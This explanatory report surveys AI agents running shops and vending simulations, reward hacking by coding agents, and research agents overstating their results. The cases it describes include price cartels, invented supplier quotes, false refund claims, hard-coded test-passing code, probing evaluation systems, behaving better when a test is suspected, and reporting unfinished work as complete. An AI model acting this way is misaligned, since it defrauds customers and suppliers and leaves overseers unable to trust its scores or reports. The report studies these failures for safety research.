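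Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. It had been able to search for prices from the start, so the procedure was in part a way to make it use an ability it already had.

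How much each change contributed is uncertain, because Anthropic kept altering the setup and never tested the changes separately. Employees had also grown tired of pressing the agent for deals, which would have improved the accounts even if the agent had stayed the same.

The AI chief executive was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the revenue from a sale. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

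The move from discounts to refunds is some of the best evidence for the helpfulness explanation. If the agent had lacked only a clear instruction to stop giving money away, it should have stopped once it had one. Instead, it gave money away in a form that the new targets didn't cover. But refunds could also have risen because sales or faulty orders did, and the report doesn't give rates that would rule this out.

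The agents also remained easy to fool. An employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and the agent ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions that an employee would buy in January, but dropped the plan as soon as another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents may have accepted what people told them because they were eager to please, or because they were poor at judging whom to believe.

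Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the setup, and they too found ways to get goods for free. Andon Labs has since tried other real businesses. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a café in Stockholm lost $6,000 while Google's Gemini ran it, and Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with a GPT model.

### The simulated version

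Andon Labs had tested models on a simulated vending machine before it helped set up the real shop. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year, paying daily fees and dealing with suppliers that may try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. Its instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete at the same location and can email one another.

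Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a new record of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in August. The article attributes this record to competitive play, but it also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 in the Arena, so the record probably comes from the single-agent test.

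Even $11,182 is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculated a good strategy could earn in a year, so the leading models have not mastered the business. Excessive kindness is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because several of the models treated customers and suppliers very badly.

Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought only from them, although it was also ordering from their competitors. It also invented quotes from rival suppliers. In the Arena, it persuaded all three of its competitors to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

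Andon Labs' own account supports these reports. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview engaged in practices such as forming price cartels, lying about refunds and using scarce supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8, released in May, still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other practices. In June, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier conduct. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock.

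### Earnings and conduct

| Model | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Record of $8,018 in February | Invented quotes, a false refund, a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Still led the single-agent test in June | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena | Honest quotes, refunded every customer, took part in some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much worse than earlier Opus models | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
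| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7, and behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena | Proposed price-fixing, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Record of $11,182 in August | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Beat Opus 5 in the Arena | Paid far more in refunds |

Among the Claude models, the highest earners behaved badly, and Opus 4.8, the best-behaved, earned little. But most of the mistakes that reduced its earnings had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped.

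Memory seems to have been part of the problem. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning and condensed its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the long reasoning filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and that the model lost details when it condensed its records to make room.

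Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when negotiating, which presumably helped it get suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices, so a model doesn't have to lie to suppliers to win.

Opus 5 gained very little by withholding refunds. TechRepublic quotes Andon Labs' figures for six Arena runs, in which Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Even if both received the same complaints, Opus 5 saved only about $108 a run, and it still lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two.

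Claudius gave away its owner's money to please customers, while Opus 5 made money for its owner at the expense of customers and suppliers. Anyone who looked at Claudius's accounts could see that something was wrong. Opus 5's accounts looked excellent, so an owner who checked nothing else would have found out about the false quotes only when a supplier or a regulator complained.

Whether the second kind of agent is misaligned depends on what its owner intended. It followed an instruction to do whatever it took, but few real business owners who said this would want the agent to break competition law in their name. Fable 5 evidently understood the difference. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it later in the same run, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the proposal. Andon Labs reported a similar sequence for Claude Opus 5, which recognised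 that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law and later suggested that competitors divide up products or agree minimum prices.

The generous and deceptive agents also ran on models from different generations. Project Vend used Sonnet models from 2025, and the deceptive models were newer. Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude in the simulation on the grounds that "ethics and integrity" mattered more than short-term gains. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model in both settings, so the difference in behavior can't be attributed to whether the customers were real or simulated.

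### Did the models know it was a simulation?

The models often wrote in their reasoning that the business wasn't real. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 looked for rules against agreeing prices with competitors, decided there were none and raised its drink prices by about 34%. On another occasion it turned down a similar deal as "risky and probably against the rules".

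If a model behaves this way only because it knows nobody will get hurt, its conduct may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. People who lie in the board game Diplomacy aren't being dishonest, since all the players have agreed to allow lying. Vending-Bench has no such agreement, but a model could infer one from an instruction to do whatever it takes.

This may not explain all of the behaviour. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds in the same simulation, although it may have been less aware that the customers were imaginary. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although a fake insurance claim in a simulation harms no more people than a fake quote. Andon Labs speculates that the model chose which offences to avoid by how easily someone could detect them, not how much harm they would do. Opus 4.8's reasoning also suggests this, because it usually seemed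 worried about a penalty when it declined to do something unethical.

The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. In 24 other simulated runs, 12 with each model, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine and Opus 4.8 in four. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

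An agent could also mistake a real deployment for a simulation. Claudius sold real drinks to real people, but its email tool couldn't send real messages and its wholesalers were Andon Labs employees. An agent that cheats whenever it believes it is in a simulation could notice details like these and cheat real customers. ZenML reports that Andon Labs now copies its real businesses into simulations it calls "digital clones". Researchers can use these to repeat a situation from a working shop many times, while giving the model fewer signs that the setting is artificial.

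## Coding agents that cheat on tests

The final balance in Vending-Bench didn't show the false quotes behind it. Automatic tests that grade code can mislead in the same way, because a program can pass them all without doing what the user wanted. Reward hacking, or cheating, means scoring well by exploiting the grader or breaking the task's rules instead of doing the task. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task, or it may have the ability and not use it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

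### How a grader can reward cheating

Suppose a developer trains a model to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year. The grader runs four tests. The years 2000 and 2024 should give "true", and 1900 and 2023 should give "false". The model submits this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function passes all four tests but is wrong about 2028. An honest attempt that only checked whether the year divides by four would be right about almost every year a user might enter, but it would fail the test for 1900. If the reward depends on passing every test, training makes the model more likely to write the first function and less likely to write the honest attempt.

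How much a model learns from cheating depends on how often its honest attempts succeed. In the made-up figures below, the model cheats successfully in 2% of its attempts on each task.

| Task | Honest successes | Successful cheating | Cheating as a share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Hard | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Nearly impossible | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

On the hardest tasks, nearly all the behavior that training reinforces is cheating. If developers hide the tests, a model can still score well by finding them.

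A faulty grader can also reward a wrong answer when nobody has broken a rule. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training problem whose published answer was incorrect. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the error, but reasoned that the published answer would probably still score better than an honest one.

### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) notes that researchers have found most known cases of cheating after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. One early case was OpenAI's o3, which METR described in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the scoring program, it cheated in about 30% of its runs. On a larger set of software tasks, where it usually couldn't see the program, the rate was below 1%. METR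 then asked o3 whether its conduct matched the user's intent, and it answered no all ten times.

Those answers show that o3 could tell what the user wanted, but not that it could have done the tasks honestly, which Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment also requires. The question itself may also have hinted at the answer, as with Opus 4.5.

A year later, cheating disrupted a whole evaluation when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but this time it also calculated the estimate under two other ways of treating them.

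| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

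Each way of scoring the cheating runs assumes something different about what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it honestly solves three, honestly fails two and cheats in five. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and assumes the agent could not have solved any of the five. Counting it as success gives 80% and assumes the agent could have solved them all. Discarding the five runs gives 60%, which is fair only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't.

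For Sol, discarding runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The curve then depended mainly on other tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

Testers normally assume that a model is trying to do the task. When it isn't, they learn less about its ability from both its passes and its failures. METR could still make a rough judgement from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. These suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research.

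Other benchmarks can have the same problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study published by the security company Dreadnode, audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the models' average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Benchmark scores that haven't been carefully audited are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do without cheating.

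The best way to find out whether a model can solve a task without cheating would be to close each exploit it used and run the task again. The model might then find another exploit, so testers could have to repeat this several times.

### Teaching models what the grader rewards

A model that cheats on tests may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, or a general tendency to do whatever a grader will reward, and the cheating alone doesn't show which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model seeking the grader's approval behaves identically to one trying to do what the user wants whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

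The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They picked pairs of coding habits that require no extra skill, such as putting text in single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model wrote about 9,200 documents, including news articles and company memos. Half described a grader that rewards single quotation marks, and half described users who prefer double ones. None described an AI acting on this information.
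3. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used single quotation marks.

The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it for their sake. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may not believe them or may recognise the conflict as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and submitted code in the users' style.

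Højmark and colleagues measured the gap between the two copies as

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ is how often a model shows a habit when it believes the grader rewards it, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader rewards the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from flattening out when a habit is already very common or very rare.

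They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that trained its capabilities without any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three comparisons. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more willing to follow any authority. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

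A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | broke its promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

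When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise about doubled in the early version and rose 68-fold in the late version. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, nearly stopped the lying. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

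To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known authority. The method identified the correct authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse that.

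They also tested two models that others had trained to cheat. On one habit, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before and 15 after. Learning to cheat therefore seems to make a model more sensitive to graders in general, though the size of the effect depends on the model.

These results are the best evidence that misdirected effort is a separate problem from lack of ability. Any coding model can use either kind of quotation mark, so difficulty can't explain why later versions of o3 increasingly chose the grader's kind. But the o3 versions came from a single training run and had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

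### Why training spreads the trait

When a model learns the wrong goal, developers usually respond by varying its training. In a well-known example, an agent trained to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always there. Moving the coin around would separate the two goals. Højmark and colleagues argue that varying the training may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards does well wherever the coin is.

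More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

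Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, split evenly across environments. A habit that earns reward in only one environment can be reinforced at most 10,000 times if there are ten environments, but at most 100 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100,000 attempts in either case, so its advantage over single-environment habits grows with the number of environments.

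*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, reaches the same conclusion using a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The relation between initial rarity and the variety needed is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in how common the trait is at first requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

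Following the user's intent is also a strategy that works in many training environments. It would have the same advantage as reward-seeking if graders always rewarded what users wanted. Varied training favors reward-seeking mainly where graders make mistakes, so better grading should help even if training becomes more varied.

### When an honest solution is out of reach

If models learned to cheat mainly on tasks they rarely solved, they should also cheat most on tasks that are beyond them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case that fits this. AISI gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. A setup error had made one exercise impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own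 evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Sol's results suggest the same thing. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, several long tasks had no data left, so Sol must have cheated in every run METR had of those tasks. But long tasks can also give a model more to exploit, and METR did not report whether Sol could have solved them without cheating.

Task difficulty can't fully explain the cheating. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. If models cheated only when they were stuck, the more capable ones should have cheated less on the same exercises. Their greater skill at finding shortcuts might offset this, but AISI thinks how developers train each model also has a large effect. Opportunity matters too, since o3 cheated far more on tasks where it could see the scoring program.

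When a model cheats on a task it can't do, its lack of ability explains why it didn't solve the task, but not why it submitted something that only looked like a solution. A coding agent can report that it failed, just as a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can say so. Stopping the cheating would not get any more of these tasks done, but the user would know which ones were unfinished.

### Whether explicit rules stop it

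Some apparent cheating may come from missing context. Looking up a published solution at work is usually just a way to save time, and a model may not realise that a benchmark forbids it. If that were the main cause, a clear rule should end the problem.

Kouremetis tested whether instructions reduce cheating, using 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts. The first prompt had no rule against cheating. The second told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third, the strictest, listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5%. Under the strictest prompt, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating.

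Rules removed about three-quarters of the cheating. Some of that drop may have come from a change in scoring rather than a better understanding of the rules. The strictest prompt made cheating an automatic failure, so even a model that aimed only at a high score had reason to stop. Confusion about the rules probably doesn't fully explain the cheating that remained, because the models had been given the rules and found a new shortcut when the old one closed, shifting from searching the web towards probing the evaluation's own systems.

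Four models cheated more under the stricter prompts, but this is weak evidence that rules can backfire. Each model attempted each task once under each prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs. With only 23 attempts per model under each prompt, a few extra cases of cheating could easily be chance.

Asking models about their conduct gives a less clear result than it did with o3. AISI found that models did not reliably acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and called those attempts wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI says may sometimes reflect a misunderstanding. Misunderstanding can't explain other cases, in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

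Written reasoning is also incomplete. In AISI's runs, models often cheated without discussing it. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 in a set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so a developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed some of those actions.

### Lower cheating rates in late 2026

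Newer models appear to cheat much less. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, and news reports drew on it early that month. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model runs every variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a forbidden boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

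| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

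OpenAI has reported a similar improvement on more ordinary work. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real company tasks are less likely to look like a test, but fewer flags can also mean that misconduct has become harder to notice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than Sol's.

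Tests of Claude Fable 5.2 give a stronger reason for caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

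This is close to an ideal test for misdirected effort, because little changed except the agent's reason to expect an inspection. The added line contained no rule and no help with the task. Fable 5.2 could evidently avoid the shortcut, and did so much more often when told that someone was measuring its behaviour. Inability and random slips can't explain that difference. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one added line in one environment.

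This result affects how to read Gray Swan's figures, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can score well without behaving as well in ordinary use. If Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% may be a poor estimate of how often it would cheat on a customer's project. Nobody has shown that it recognised them. The honeypot comparison also did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models.

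Anthropic's own audits suggest that the possibility is serious. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic's investigators found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a significant choice. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

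Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at equal rates in Gray Swan's test. On a broader benchmark of honeypots that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Users can't infer from either benchmark how often the models would cheat on other work.

Some of the cheating was also easy to miss. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's runs, they thought the graders had mistakenly marked honest solutions as cheating. On closer inspection, they found that the model had misreported the numbers its code used, and that the difference mattered. Fable 5.2 also exploited known weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and had really improved only on one recognisable kind of shortcut.

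Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic's report on an earlier Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they could have learned to avoid detection. December's lower rates are therefore good news only to the extent that they hold when models don't expect anyone to check.

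### Remedies and how far they carry over

The most direct remedy is to fix the graders so that they don't reward cheating during training. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement partly to changes in how it grades reinforcement learning and partly to the text it used for the model's initial training. But a developer can only fix the exploits it finds, and training continues to reward models that are good at hiding the rest.

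With another approach, inoculation prompting, developers accept that some cheating will be rewarded. The training prompt tells the model that the shortcut is allowed, so taking it no longer goes against the developer's wishes. This is meant to keep a habit of cheating from turning into a more general disregard for instructions. InternetUA reports an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects in other settings.

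Developers can also try to teach the model why it should behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits.

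This is encouraging because giving advice is different from facing a dilemma oneself, so the model must have learned something broader than the right answers to one test. But a developer who had trained on cases like the test, and then looked only at that test, would have wrongly thought the problem was solved. A long programming task with a flawed grader is even less like the fictional dilemmas than giving advice is, and on such tasks reinforcement learning may be rewarding cheating.

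Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team now puts more of its effort into finding the causes of misconduct and detecting it from a model's internal activity, partly because newer models can reason more without writing it down. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that broader effects are possible, but Lindsey's judgement came seven months later and covers a wider range of attempts.

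Reward-seeking could be one reason for the narrow results. If a model behaves well only where it expects a grader to reward good behavior, alignment training may just make it better at predicting where that is. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could test this on a model after its alignment training. One copy would learn that graders reward honesty, and another that they reward finishing the task by any means. If alignment training had changed what the model aims for, both copies should be about equally honest.

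## Unsupervised research projects with overstated results

Research projects often have no automatic tests, so someone has to read the agent's own account of the work and decide whether to believe it. In an April 2026 report for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt described giving such projects to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He often let them run unsupervised for long periods, with one agent planning the work and giving tasks to others. The models regularly oversold what they had done. He concluded that they were misaligned in an everyday sense, though he saw no sign of a hidden plan.

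### Unfinished work and unreported cheating

Opus 4.5 often left large, loosely specified jobs incomplete and then reported that it had finished. One of these jobs was a small project that included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to miss that B is A. Greenblatt told the model to work on its own and be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and no program could easily check the result.

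The model's final reports contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, but mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all. If a reviewing agent pointed out a gap, the model might call it a known limitation, leave it for future work or cite a lack of time even though it had no deadline. It responded much better when a human user hinted that something was missing.

Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window of 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Greenblatt suspects that it got less reward in training when it ran out of room. But Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to stop at about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

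Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly incomplete but cheated more. On some sets of very hard tasks, Greenblatt saw it cheat well over half the time. In one project, several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and he asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach got its high score by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't point this out, and Greenblatt wasted time having it combine and tune the results. When he asked, it immediately said there had been cheating.

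Some of the cheating began with normal steps in the work. For example, someone building a software exploit may simulate parts of it at first, but agents sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes.

### The asynchronous conversion

Opus 4.5 showed several of these habits when it failed to convert a program to asynchronous code. It left the program running on the old functions, then described this in its closing summary as a way to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt briefly tried the program, it didn't work. Even after he repeated the instruction more plainly, he had to ask several times whether the model had completed everything.

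Missing context is an unlikely cause, because the model's own plan had made the goal clear. The model was under pressure from training to leave existing tests alone. Greenblatt suggests it may also have avoided switching them to the new functions because that would have made it more obvious if those functions didn't work.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Redwood Research report had seen the same thing with Opus 4.6. The model would add a new function beside the old one, move some of the code over to it and report the job as complete. It had never finished the job when the program used the old function in more than about 100 places. This looks like a limit of ability, since the failure depended on the size of the task.

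The same reader also saw evidence of unused ability. Opus 4.6 would identify the right solution to a design problem, dismiss it as too large a change and apply a quick patch instead. When the reader made it undo the patch, it implemented the right solution, usually in less time than the patch had taken.

### Asking the model directly

When Greenblatt asked whether a model had followed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. Questions about specific problems had a similar effect. In one case, he had agents write questions that each took several steps to answer, like "In which city was the author of *Dracula* born?", which requires first identifying the author. The agents mistakenly included one of the intermediate answers in each question. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problems. When he asked if there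 were any issues, it immediately identified the mistake.

These answers suggest that the model could recognise the faults but didn't volunteer them. The omissions also tended to make the work look better than it was. Random slips should sometimes do the opposite, but Greenblatt virtually never saw a model say that it might have done a bad job. When a model did admit failure, it tended to blame something outside its control.

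He calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, which means trying to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of doing it well. He doesn't think the models plan it. He suspects they learned many habits that earned reward in training, mostly on tasks where graders could not easily tell good results from ones that only looked good.

One of his readers, who runs an AI security company, described a response to the same problem. Much of the company's work on each task is giving the model a strong impression that someone can and will check everything it does. We would expect this to help if the model's effort was misdirected. But the company also supplies missing context by telling the model what good work looks like, and the reader gave no measurements.

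Greenblatt still says that many of his examples could be failures of ability, and most of them can be read either way:

| What Greenblatt saw | Evidence of misdirected effort | Evidence of missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Large jobs left unfinished | The model admits it when asked | It falls short again after plain instructions |
| Flaws in data not mentioned | It names them at once when asked | Noticing a flaw without a hint is a separate skill |
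| Difficult requirements relaxed | It doesn't always mention the change | It may not see that the easier problem is worthless |
| Few tests of the whole program | Narrower tests are more likely to pass | It may have poor judgement about testing |
| Another agent's cheating not reported | It knew about the cheating | Agents easily believe one another's write-ups |

Direct questions can give away the expected answer, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. When he questioned Opus 4.5 about an imaginary time limit, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He considers that explanation little better than a guess from another AI that has read the transcript.

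### Research tasks that were once too hard

*three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, gives a clearer example of missing ability. Its author asked 12 models to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. Two players reveal pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. A judge sees six pixels and picks a winner. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

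Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but from GPT-3.5 onwards newer models met more of the requirements. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o often left empty placeholders in place of the hardest code, much as Opus 4.5 skipped the hard parts of its projects. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote nearly correct programs with subtle mistakes. In one, a missing minus sign made the opponents play as partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

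Steady progress of this kind is what we would expect if the models had lacked ability. A user who saw only whether each program worked would have noticed no improvement for years, and models could likewise be improving unnoticed at research they still do badly. But this was a single task with a known answer, and the list of requirements made it easy to grade. The result does not show that models are improving at research whose quality experts dispute.

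### Checklists, reviewers and fresh agents

The Redwood Research report describes several remedies that Greenblatt tried. Written instructions to be thorough and not stop early often had no effect. A checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat, and requiring a second agent to review the work helped more. He then added software that wouldn't let the agent stop until it wrote a sentence confirming that it had completed the checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

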